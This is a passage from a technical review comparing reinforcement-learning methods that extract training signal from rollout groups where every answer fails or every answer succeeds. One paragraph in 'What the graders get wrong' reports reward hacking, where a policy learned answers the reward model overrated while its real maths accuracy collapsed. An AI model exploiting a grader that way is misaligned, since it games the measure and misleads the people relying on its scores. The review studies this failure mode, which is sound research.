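For small updates, the formulas in the table imply that partial credit raises $p$ faster than GRPO does only if $1 - a > b(1-b)$. This always holds when $a$ starts below ¾, so partial credit helps when the early steps are the obstacle. It does slight harm when only the final step is the obstacle. For example, the condition fails at $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.1$, where the model nearly always starts well and nearly always misses the last step. There, SGPO's first update would raise $p$ about 2% less than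 GRPO's.

### Separate bands for wrong and right answers

A reward model needs only the question and the answer, whereas a judge that compares each failure with a worked solution needs that solution too. The reward model is a network trained on comparisons between better and worse answers to give each answer a single score. Simply adding this score to the verifier's mark can put a polished wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

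Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, rule this out by giving wrong and right answers separate ranges. Their method, HERO, first splits the group by the verifier's marks. Within each part it rescales the reward-model scores $s_i$ so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes almost exactly 1:

$$u_i = \frac{s_i - \min s}{\max s - \min s + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, u_i & \text{if the verifier rejects } y_i \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta\, u_i & \text{if the verifier accepts } y_i \end{cases}$$

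The minimum and maximum cover only the rollouts with the same mark. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in SGPO.) When the training problems are easy to verify, $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, so wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For other training sets, both are 0.1.

HERO doesn't switch formulas between groups; a uniform group just uses one band instead of two. In an all-fail group, the failure that the reward model scores highest gets about $+\alpha$ and the one it scores lowest gets $-\alpha$, even if their original scores were almost the same. HERO partly guards against this by multiplying all the rewards in a group by a weight between 0.4 and 3, which is larger when the reward model's scores are more spread out. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation would cancel this weight and, in a uniform group, the width of the band, but Tao and colleagues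 do not specify whether they do so.

The HERO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, with 2,000 training problems in each setting. A problem is "hard to verify" if its answer is difficult for a rule-based checker to grade, such as a list of cases or a family of functions. The mathematics is not necessarily harder.

| Training problems | Test problems | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
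| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Both | Easy to verify | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Both | Hard to verify | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO comes first in every row, and it also had the best averages on a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. The third row is the most informative about fallbacks. A checker that rejects most correct answers produces many groups of zeros, and verifier-only training left the model slightly worse than the 48.2 it scored before reinforcement learning. HERO reached 56.8, but the reward model alone got to 55.1. Most of the improvement in that setting therefore came from having a second grader at all. (The reward-model runs for hard and mixed training have identical scores on all four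 easy benchmarks, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

The bands do matter when the verifier works. With easy-to-verify training data, HERO scored 62.0 on the easy tests, while a plain weighted sum of the two rewards scored between 55.9 and 58.7, not meaningfully better than the verifier alone.

In an ablation, Tao and colleagues found that ranking wrong answers helps more than ranking right ones. A run with graded scores for wrong answers and a flat 1 for right answers scored 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on the hard ones. The comparison run scored 59.4 and 62.2. It apparently graded only the right answers, since neither figure matches the verifier-only run. Full HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. These hard-test figures seem to come from one of the two benchmarks averaged in the table. The results are good evidence that differences between failures are worth learning from. But HERO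 also grades the wrong answers in mixed groups, so we can't tell from the ablation how much of the gain came from all-fail groups.

### Checking intermediate results

Instead of adding a model's opinion to the verifier's mark, a trainer can give the verifier more to check. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, do this in the first of two training stages. Before training starts, a teacher model that knows the final answer breaks each problem into a chain of sub-questions, about three or four on average, and writes down the answer to each. During training:

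1. The model attempts the original problem eight times, and the verifier marks the final answers.
2. If the mean reward is at least 0.5, the group goes into the update as usual.
3. If it is below 0.5, the trainer discards the group and samples eight new rollouts on a prompt that lists the sub-questions before the problem. The model doesn't see the teacher's answers.
4. The verifier checks each sub-answer, and GRPO compares the new rollouts with each other.

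The reward depends on $L$, the number of sub-answers that are correct before the first wrong one. With $m$ sub-questions, it is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbb{1}[L = m \text{ and the final answer is correct}]$$

A rollout that gets the first two of four sub-questions right and misses the third scores 0.25, even if it gets the fourth right. If it misses the first, it scores 0 even with a correct final answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues want to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but the rule also withholds credit from a model that solves the problem by a different route and misses one of the teacher's questions.

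With eight rollouts, the threshold of 0.5 discards all-fail groups and also mixed groups with one, two or three correct answers, which plain GRPO could have used. On a prompt with $p = 0.25$, the rule replaces 89% of all groups, but only 10% of all groups are all-fail. The other 79% each contain at least one verified success, which the rule discards. The replacement rollouts also answer a different prompt, one with sub-questions, so the model has to carry over what it learns to problems without them.

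It evidently does. After the first stage alone, Qwen3-8B-Instruct averaged 65.86% on four benchmarks, against 55.80% with plain GRPO on the same 2,400 problems. With a second training set, the averages were 62.36% and 53.58%. The second stage, which grades the reasoning in correct answers, added another 0.5 and 2.4 points respectively. The first-stage gains are much larger than SGPO's, but the benchmarks contain only 198 science questions and 194 maths problems, and no training run was repeated. GRPO had as much optimizer budget as both stages together, but the first stage samples 16 rollouts instead of eight whenever it replaces a group.

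Liu, Xu and colleagues also varied the threshold:

| Groups the trainer replaces | DAPO-Math | Big-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 55.80 | 53.58 |
| 0–1 correct of 8 | 63.81 | 59.20 |
| 0–3 correct of 8 | 65.86 | 62.36 |
| 0–5 correct of 8 | 64.10 | 54.24 |
| All | 58.54 | – |

The narrowest rule already produces most of the gain. Replacing too many groups loses much of that gain on DAPO-Math and nearly all of it on Big-Math. None of these settings replaces only all-fail groups, so it remains unclear whether discarding groups with a few successes helps or merely does little harm.

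The environment responds to every action an agent takes, so agents don't need a teacher to supply intermediate results. *TRCA* uses those responses to score each step of a rollout. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes/no rules for each benchmark. The rules cover whether an action revealed something relevant to the task, whether the environment rejected it, and whether it completed part of the task. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so training needs no judge.

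A rollout earns most of the credit for a rule the first time it satisfies that rule, which limits what an agent can gain by repeating a useful action. Each action's advantage is the sum of two parts. The first compares whole rollouts by outcome, as in GRPO. The second compares actions that different rollouts took in similar situations, using the rewards that followed. As in *EP-GRPO*, the second part is always included, and it is the only part left when the outcomes tie.

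Early in training, 85.6% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's groups tied because no rollout succeeded. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, this model reached a success rate of 92.0% with *TRCA* and 77.9% with GRPO. Some of that gain does not come from the rules, since two methods without rules also beat GRPO. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions in similar situations, reached 86.7%, and GraphGPO reached 91.7%. The rules made a clearer difference on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the success rates were 78.4% with *TRCA*, 75.5% with GraphGPO, 71.4% with GRPO and 65.0% with GiGPO.

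### What the graders get wrong

The reward model in HERO distinguishes poorly between correct and incorrect answers to hard-to-verify problems. Tao and colleagues collected 750 answers to 250 such problems and counted how many wrong ones scored above a threshold.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 46.4% | 91.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 33.5% | 84.2% |
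| Reward model, threshold 5 | 23.9% | 73.8% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| Best rule-based verifier | 0.0% | 68.4% |

In a mixed group, HERO's bands keep a wrong answer that the verifier rejects from scoring above one that it accepts. An all-fail group has no such protection, so whichever answer the reward model scores highest gets the largest advantage.

On the problems in the last row, even the best rule-based verifier rejects almost a third of correct answers, so some all-fail groups contain answers that are right. A reward model that ranks those answers highest is correcting the verifier's mistake, which is easier to justify than ranking one wrong answer above another. This may explain some of HERO's advantage with hard-to-verify training.

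It is hard to say how well these graders rank answers that are actually wrong. Tao and colleagues measured how often the reward model puts a correct answer above a wrong one within mixed groups. The median was 92% and the mean 79%, and in 13.7% of groups it did about as well as chance. But a grader could be good at separating right answers from wrong ones and still be bad at ranking the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also assess their judges indirectly, by the accuracy of the models the judges help train. They acknowledge that noise from the judge can make SGPO worse than GRPO when failures are short or go wrong early. Average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.2% when they asked the judge four times where the mistake was and took the majority answer.

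A larger grader does not clearly help. Replacing HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the easy-test score from 62.0 to 62.8 but lowered the hard-test score from 73.2 to 71.4.

Graders can also become less accurate during training, as the policy finds answers that the grader overrates. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model as the only reward, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a maths benchmark, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and near zero by step 150. On easy-to-verify problems, accuracy held steady at around 80%. A grader used only as a fallback is less exposed to this problem because verified successes on other prompts still train the model toward correct answers. But on a prompt that the model never solves, the second grader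 is the only source of reward.

Checking sub-answers avoids most of these problems, but it relies on the teacher's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues had two annotators inspect 200 chains, and in every one the later questions depended on earlier results. This does not show that the teacher's answers are correct. If the teacher has the first sub-answer wrong, a model that gets it right scores 0 for the entire rollout.

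### Extra supervision or a better use of failures?

All four methods give the trainer information that plain GRPO doesn't have. SGPO's judge reads reference solutions, HERO's reward model was trained on other graded answers, SCOPE-RL's teacher supplies intermediate results, and a much stronger model wrote the rules for TRCA. So a gain over GRPO could mean that all-fail groups are a good place to add a reward signal, or just that more supervision makes a better model.

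HERO and TRCA use the second grader in every group, so their results can't distinguish the two. SGPO differs from GRPO only in all-fail groups, so its gain of 0.7 to 2.5 points is the value of adding the judge there. It doesn't test whether the same judge would have helped as much, or more, in mixed groups.

An ablation in *SCOPE-RL* separates the effect of the easier prompt from that of the finer reward. All the runs below use the same training problems:

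| Prompt for replaced groups | Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | Final answer | 55.80 |
| With sub-questions | Final answer | 57.63 |
| With sub-questions | Each correct sub-answer counts | 60.19 |
| With sub-questions | Sub-answers count up to the first wrong one | 65.86 |

The sub-questions account for less than 2 points of the 10-point gain, so the finer reward matters much more than the hint. Over half the gain comes from the last change, which adds no information and only withholds credit for sub-answers that follow a mistake. That effect is surprisingly large and comes from single runs, so I would want to see it repeated.

 

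The most direct evidence that models can learn from failures comes from a side experiment by Chen and colleagues. They collected answers in advance, kept only the groups in which all six were wrong, and trained on the judge's scores for them. The average over four benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 50.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 52.7% to 54.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training on correct answers alone gave 49.5% and 54.2%. Shuffling the judge's scores within each group would show how much of the improvement from training on failures depends on the ranking.

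## Fallbacks for all-fail groups that need no second grader

A trainer can also use an all-fail group without ranking the failures. It can make all of them less likely, which requires only the verifier's zeros, or it can train the model on a correct answer from outside the group.

### Imaginary rewards

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes a remedy called adaptive virtual sample policy optimization (AVSPO), which includes artificial reward values when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation.

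Suppose all eight rollouts fail and the trainer adds one imaginary reward of 1. The nine rewards have a mean of 1/9 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}/9 \approx 0.31$, so each real failure gets

$$A = \frac{0 - 1/9}{\sqrt{8}/9} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{8}} \approx -0.35$$

The imaginary sample would get +2.83, which exactly balances the eight penalties. But it has no text to make more likely, so only the penalties affect the model.

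In an ordinary group the advantages sum to zero, so a step that all eight rollouts share gets no net push, apart from the effect of dividing by answer length. Here the eight advantages sum to −2.83, so the update makes shared steps less likely too, even if they are correct. For example, if all eight answers set up the right equation and then solve it wrongly, the model becomes less likely to set up the right equation.

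AVSPO's virtual rewards for an all-fail group are at most 0.1, but their scale hardly matters because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In a group of eight, a single virtual reward of 0.1 gives each failure an advantage of −0.35, the same as a virtual reward of 1 would. The number of virtual rewards matters more. AVSPO adds $\lceil G\sqrt{\text{ACR}} \rceil$ of them, where ACR is the share of zero-variance groups in the batch. If half the groups have zero variance, a group of eight gets six virtual rewards, evenly spaced from 0.1 downward, and each failure gets −0.73. The trainer adds virtual rewards only when the ACR exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts slowly. In all-success groups, the virtual rewards are below 1, so every success gets a positive advantage.

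AVSPO improved accuracy over GRPO by 4 to 6 points on models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The share of zero-variance groups also fell, from 28–45% to 11–18%, but this is weaker evidence because the count may include the virtual rewards, which would guarantee part of the drop.

### Where the lost probability goes

Making every failure less likely does raise the success probability on average. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all rollouts, so its average over failures alone must point away from success. If each failure in an all-fail group has an advantage of $-c$, the expected update on a prompt is

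$$c\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

This is a positive multiple of the gradient of $p$. This result holds for the first update after sampling, without clipping or division by length. With $p = 0.01$, groups of eight and $c = 0.35$, the penalties add about 13% to the expected update from plain GRPO.

However, the effects of individual penalties vary widely around the average. Suppose a model can give only three answers: a common mistake A (60%), a rarer mistake B (39%) and the correct answer C (1%). Each answer has one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities. A small penalty on A therefore helps C a little, but a penalty on B hurts C, because A gains more probability than B loses. Averaged over the mistakes the model samples, C gains, but the gain is only about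 a seventh the size of the change that either penalty causes.

The useful part of the update shrinks as $p$ does, while the random part stays about the same size. If the model has no chance of solving the problem and no small change in its weights would give it one, $\nabla p$ is zero and the update is only noise.

The number of possible answers matters as well. If there are only two, making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely by the same amount. On an open-ended maths problem, most of the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to other wrong answers.

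### Penalties that do not depend on a contrast

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, penalize all-fail groups without adding virtual rewards. They multiply the centred rewards by a weight that depends on the share $\hat\rho$ of correct rollouts. Their simplest rule, Linear-R, uses $1/\hat\rho$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \hat\rho}{\hat\rho}$$

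A wrong answer then gets −1 however many of the other answers are right. At $\hat\rho = 0$ the formula is 0/0, so Linear-R uses −1 there too. Plateau-R is a milder version that gives −½ in an all-fail group.

| Rule | Wrong answer, 0 of 8 correct | Wrong answer, 1 of 8 correct | Correct answer, 1 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| AVSPO, one virtual reward | −0.35 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
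| AVSPO, six virtual rewards | −0.73 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Linear-R | −1 | −1 | +7 |
| Plateau-R | −0.50 | −0.57 | +4 |

With six virtual rewards, AVSPO penalizes a failure about twice as much when no rollout succeeds as when one does, while Linear-R's penalty has no such jump.

The benefit of asymmetric weighting depends on the model's success rate at the start of training. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, of which it initially solved 2.5%. Linear-R and Plateau-R reached about 80%, while GRPO levelled off around 74%. Three runs of Linear-R gave the same result, and asymmetric weighting also did better with a different base model on grade-school maths. But asymmetric weighting made no meaningful difference on two models that already solved 30% to 40% of their problems after supervised fine-tuning.

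The gains may not come from the all-fail groups, since these rules also give much more weight to rare successes. Uniform-R, another rule in the same comparison, divides by $\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)$, so its penalty also approaches −1 as $\hat\rho$ goes to zero, but it did no better than GRPO. If the implementation used that limit for all-fail groups, penalizing them was not enough to produce the gains.

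### Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty

The rules so far give every token of a failed answer the same penalty. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, vary it from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), leaves mixed groups to GRPO and uses the model's entropy in the others. The entropy $H_{i,t}$ measures how undecided the model was when it chose token $t$ of rollout $i$. It is zero if only one token was possible and high if many were about equally likely. The advantages are

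$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, H_{i,t} & \text{if all rollouts succeed} \\[4pt] -\alpha\left(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\right) & \text{if all rollouts fail} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ in the main experiments. The trainer treats the entropies as fixed numbers, so the model can't raise its advantage by changing them directly.

Suppose the most uncertain token in an answer has an entropy of 2. A token with entropy 1.5 gets +0.15 if the group succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. A routine token with entropy 0.1 gets +0.01 and −0.19. Le and colleagues argue that reasoning branches at uncertain tokens, such as a word that begins a check or a change of approach, so successes should reinforce these tokens more than routine text. After a failure, the model may still need the same branching points to find a better path, so RL-ZVP penalizes them least.

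This rule doesn't penalize the most uncertain token, and it penalizes routine tokens heavily. But when the model is nearly certain of a token, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, so even a large advantage barely changes that probability. Most of the effect falls on tokens of middling uncertainty. A single very uncertain token can also raise the maximum uncertainty, which increases the penalty on the rest of the answer.

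RL-ZVP penalizes every failure in the group by an amount that depends on how uncertain the model was, so it doesn't rank the failures by quality. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes LENS as penalizing a wrong answer more the more confident the model was in it, which puts the failures in an order. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers SC-GRPO, which constructs advantages for all-fail groups from the diversity of the answers.

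Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with plain GRPO and with two ways of avoiding zero-variance groups: dynamic sampling and GRESO, which predicts such groups from past results and skips them. The scores below are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks.

| Method | Rollouts used | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same as RL-ZVP | 31.1 | 49.9 |
| Dynamic sampling | Same as RL-ZVP | 30.6 | 35.1 |
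| Dynamic sampling | 3 to 5 times as many | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| GRESO | Same as RL-ZVP | 29.6 | 35.9 |
| GRESO | 3 to 5 times as many | 32.4 | 49.0 |
| RL-ZVP | – | 33.9 | 55.1 |

RL-ZVP has the best average at both sizes, even against filters that used several times as many rollouts. With equal rollouts, the filters do badly on the larger model because it solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each early batch. They discarded almost every group and so made far fewer updates. The GRPO run on the larger model also dropped sharply in the first 200 steps before recovering, which may account for some of RL-ZVP's 5-point lead.

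### Evidence for and against pushing every failure down

The ablations by Le and colleagues give little evidence that the all-fail half of RL-ZVP helps on its own. Across three benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% with GRPO, 47.3% with only the all-fail penalties, 47.8% with only the all-success rewards, and 49.9% with the full method. Most of the full method's lead over GRPO comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 6.6 points higher. It led by 0.9 and 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks.

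With flat advantages of +1 for successes and −1 for failures, the average was 46.9%, about the same as with GRPO. Le and colleagues conclude that the entropy weighting is essential. But a flat 1 is also much larger than most of the advantages that RL-ZVP gives, so the flat version may have failed because its advantages were too large. The results are sensitive to size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the gain over GRPO disappeared, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the model did worse than with GRPO. Since these averages come from the same benchmarks as the main results, the gain at the best $\alpha$ is probably somewhat optimistic.

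Others have had less success with RL-ZVP on mathematics. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, tested it as a baseline on three instruction-tuned models, and it scored 2.1, 2.4 and 0.2 points below GRPO on mathematics. On programming, it matched GRPO for one model and beat it by 4 to 5 points for the other two. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on zero-advantage groups and found that a signal meant to track whether each token is correct beat RL-ZVP's entropy weighting by an average of 3.2 points.

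Lowering the probability of all failed responses can help a weak model early in training, when its most common mistakes take up much of its probability. Once a model is reasonably good, it seems to have little effect or do slight harm on mathematics. This fits the calculation above, but none of these studies measured how noisy the penalties were. Asymmetric weighting and full RL-ZVP also change the updates from groups that contain successes, so their gains are weak evidence about all-fail groups.

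### The off-policy problem

Penalties discourage wrong answers but don't give the model a correct one to learn from. An expert or a stronger model can supply one, but the policy gradient requires rollouts sampled from the model being trained. Training on an outside answer is therefore off-policy, and the answer may contain steps that the model would almost never take.

The usual correction is an importance ratio. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by the token's probability under the model being trained (the student), divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Suppose a teacher chose a token with probability 0.9 and the student would choose it with probability 0.001. The ratio is about 0.001, so the correction removes almost all of the contribution from a step the student needs to learn. Without the correction, the token counts in full, and the student's weights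 may have to change a lot to make it likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, argue that such changes lead the student to imitate the surface of the expert's text rather than its reasoning.

Their own comparison partly supports this. ReLIFT, which alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on expert solutions to the hardest problems, averaged 23.2% on six benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.9% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two were level. But LUFFY, which adds the expert solution to the group as an extra rollout, beat GRPO by about 2 points at both sizes, so off-policy text can help.

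### A correct answer close to the student's own

Wang and colleagues propose PICO (policy-compatible reinforcement learning), in which a teacher and the student together write the successful response that an all-fail group lacks. The teacher is a 4-billion-parameter model that can see an expert solution, while the student sees only the problem.

1. The student attempts the problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, the trainer uses the group as it is.
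2. If all eight fail, the two models write a ninth answer token by token. At each position the trainer takes the student's 50 likeliest tokens and keeps those that are also among the teacher's top $k$.
3. It starts with $k = 1$ and raises $k$ until the tokens it keeps hold at least 80% of the student's probability. If $k = 20$ isn't enough, the student chooses that token alone.
4. The trainer samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities.
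5. The verifier checks the finished answer. If it is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures.

The group now has one success and seven failures. PICO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the success gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If the joint answer is wrong, all the advantages remain zero.

The 80% rule keeps the importance ratio close to 1, so no single token is far from what the student would have written. If the remaining tokens hold a share $Z$ of the student's probability, the ratio for each of them at the first update is $Z$, which is never below 0.8. In practice, $Z$ averaged between 0.91 and 0.94.

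Small differences add up over a long answer. An average $Z$ of 0.94 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.06 per token, or roughly 60 over 1,000 tokens, so the student could still be extremely unlikely to write the complete answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction works only token by token. It doesn't account for the student's low chance of producing the preceding text by itself, so the update is a biased estimate of the true policy gradient.

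PICO did better than GRPO at both model sizes:

| Average accuracy, six benchmarks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Strongest competing method | 29.8 | 33.6 |
| PICO | 32.0 | 35.4 |

An ablation on four maths benchmarks separates the effect of having a correct answer from the effect of having one close to the student's own. GRPO averaged 32.7% and full PICO 37.2%. PICO averaged 35.3% without the importance ratio and 33.8% when the teacher wrote the answer alone, so most of the gain depended on keeping the answer close to the student's own.

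Wang and colleagues report that joint decoding found a correct answer for about 80% of the all-fail maths groups with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one. These rates are surprisingly high, because the 80% rule lets the teacher remove only tokens to which the student gives a 20% chance or less. Ordinary sampling methods also prune unlikely tokens, without any teacher, and this often makes answers more accurate. The ablations don't include a control that prunes tokens without a teacher, so we can't tell how much of the rescue rate depends on the expert solution.

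PICO also lengthened the average training step from 28.3 to 43.6 minutes, while raising the share of groups with a learning signal from 57% to 92%. At equal training time, its lead over GRPO might be smaller, although the GRPO runs had mostly stopped improving.

The method also works for agents, though it rescues a smaller share of all-fail groups. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, it found a success for 36% of them. The success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 79.1%, compared with 71.6% for GRPO. In that experiment the teacher and the student started as the same model, so the teacher's only advantage was seeing an expert's solution.

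### Taking over from a failed run

A trainer can use the environment state that a failed agent reached. For example, an agent that has found the right object but can't work out where to put it has already done part of the task. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) has a teacher take over from such a state and return control as soon as the student can finish the task.

VH-GPO (verified handoff for group policy optimization) first picks a failed run and restores a late state in which enough steps remain. A frozen teacher tries to complete the task from there. If it can't, the trainer goes back to earlier states until the teacher succeeds or the attempts run out. The trainer then lets the student continue alone from points along the teacher's path to find the earliest one from which the student succeeds. New samples must confirm that success. The resulting run has the student's original beginning,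 a short stretch by the teacher and an ending by the student.

The success doesn't enter the GRPO comparison. Instead, VH-GPO adds three losses to the training objective:

- One teaches the student to prefer the teacher's action at the first point where the teacher and the failed run differ.
- Another trains it to imitate the teacher's stretch.
- The third reinforces the ending that the student produced.

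Only the teacher's stretch is off-policy, and it begins in a situation that the student reached on its own.

| Success rate | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 7B, ALFWorld | 1.5B, WebShop | 7B, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.4 | 78.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 94.5 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| VH-GPO | 94.8 | 95.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |

VH-GPO's 35-point gain over GRPO on ALFWorld overstates what the teacher adds. GraphGPO, which uses no teacher and only assigns credit to individual actions more finely, comes within about 2 points of VH-GPO in every column. The GRPO baseline is also weak, since *TRCA* reports 77.9% for GRPO on ALFWorld with a model of the same size.

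The ablations are more informative about the off-policy problem. With the smaller model, letting the teacher finish the whole task reduced success from 94.8% to 87.0%. That version also drops the loss on the student's ending, which alone reduced success to 90.6%. About 3.6 of the 7.8 points therefore seem to come from making the student imitate more of the teacher's actions than it needed. Removing the imitation of the teacher's short stretch reduced success even more, to 80.5%, so the student evidently needs some off-policy text, but not much.

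More attempts by the student did not replace the teacher. GRPO reached only 64.3% with four extra complete rollouts for each selected all-fail group. VH-GPO also added little computation, because it treats at most two groups per update. In the runs with the larger model, all the additional attempts generated less than 3% as many tokens as the ordinary rollouts. The method requires an environment that the trainer can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a text simulation but often impossible on a live website.

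### Supplied answers, teacher feedback and hints

If the correct output is very short, the trainer can add it to the group. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose which of two descriptions better fits a person's emotions in a video. When all four sampled choices are wrong, the trainer appends the correct label with an advantage of $+u$ and gives each wrong choice $-u$. The value $u$ is one minus the model's current probability for the correct label, so the correction shrinks as the model learns. The appended label creates little off-policy problem because the model only chooses between two labels. In the full method, this step raised accuracy from 78.9% to 79.8% on natural pairs and from 85.6% to 88.2% on pairs with deliberately inserted errors.

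A teacher can also score the student's own failed answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. This avoids training on text unfamiliar to the student, but it mostly produces penalties, since the teacher tends to assign the student's tokens low probability. Han and colleagues use it only for all-fail groups, weight it by how often the teacher solves the problem, and add fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers to balance the penalties. Their method beat GRPO by 1.3 to 3.8 points on maths and by 7 to 12 points on programming. Adding distillation to every group gave no consistent gain on maths.

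The restriction to hard problems appears to matter on its own. When Han and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with distillation alone, they got the best results using only about 2,000 of the 57,000 available problems, which the student always failed and the teacher always solved. *DiffGate* (2026) and *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) also restrict the teacher's token-level guidance to failed rollouts, though they include failures in mixed groups.

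The teacher can be the student itself, given extra information. *HDPO* (Ding, 2026) shows the model the true answer to a problem it always fails, keeps the correct solutions it then writes, and trains it to produce them without seeing the answer. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows the teacher what went wrong in the failed attempts. In its worked example, five of eight rollouts hit the length limit and three relied on the same kind of faulty program. A shared penalty of −0.35 would treat these failures alike, but the model could learn what to change from a description of them.

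With a hint in its prompt, the student still writes the answer itself, but with help it won't have later. Wang and colleagues object that it may learn to continue from the hint without learning to get that far alone. Prefix-RFT, which starts some answers with part of an expert solution, illustrates the risk. It averaged 25.5% with their 4-billion-parameter model, below GRPO's 27.9%, though it did slightly better than GRPO on the agent tasks. The sub-questions in *SCOPE-RL* showed that hints can work, but most of the gain there came from the finer reward.

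Training on a supplied correct solution does not always work better than penalizing failures. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* compared ReLIFT, which fine-tunes on teacher solutions, with RL-ZVP, which penalizes failed responses, on models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. ReLIFT did better on image tasks but slightly worse on text and video, with differences of about a point or less.

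## When every rollout succeeds: switching to length or quality

When all eight answers to a problem are correct, the verifier gives them the same score, but some may still be better than others. One might take 400 tokens while another takes 2,000 and checks the same sum three times. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while an ordinary language model needs about ten.

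Correct answers to the same prompt differ enough in length for GRPO to compare them. *LEAD* (2026) examined 8,877 groups with at least four correct answers, from late in a training run that already rewarded brevity. The shortest correct answer was typically 22% shorter than the group mean, and the gap was 10% or less in only 4% of the groups.

On a prompt the model hasn't mastered, a shorter answer may be worse. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks at a moderate length and falls if the reasoning gets longer or shorter. Designers therefore usually reward the second aim, such as brevity, only once the model succeeds.

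### What a permanent length penalty does

A common length penalty compares each correct answer with the other correct answers in its group:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{\ell_i - \operatorname{mean}(\ell)}{\operatorname{std}(\ell)}\right) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length in tokens, the mean and standard deviation are taken over correct answers only, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sigmoid function keeps the penalty between 0 and $\alpha$, so every correct answer still scores above every wrong one.

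GRPO can nevertheless push a correct answer down. In the example that Li and colleagues give, three of six answers are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Without the penalty, each has an advantage of +1. With it, their rewards are 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The three failures score 0, so the group mean is 0.255, and the longest correct answer falls below it with an advantage of −0.17. (That figure uses the sample standard deviation, while the +1 uses the population one. With the population version throughout, the result is −0.18.)

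The penalty in this example is unusually strong, with rewards that correspond to $\alpha = 1$, whereas the training runs in the same paper used at most 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the 4,000-token answer would keep an advantage of +0.86. But once most answers are correct, milder penalties can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. In a second example, with eight of ten answers correct, all six published length rewards that Li and colleagues checked did this to at least one correct answer.

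Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, look for a general condition. Suppose a correct answer earns $w$ for being correct, and every answer also earns an auxiliary score for qualities such as brevity. According to their proof, some correct answer gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct answers' average total reward is below the group mean. This simplifies to

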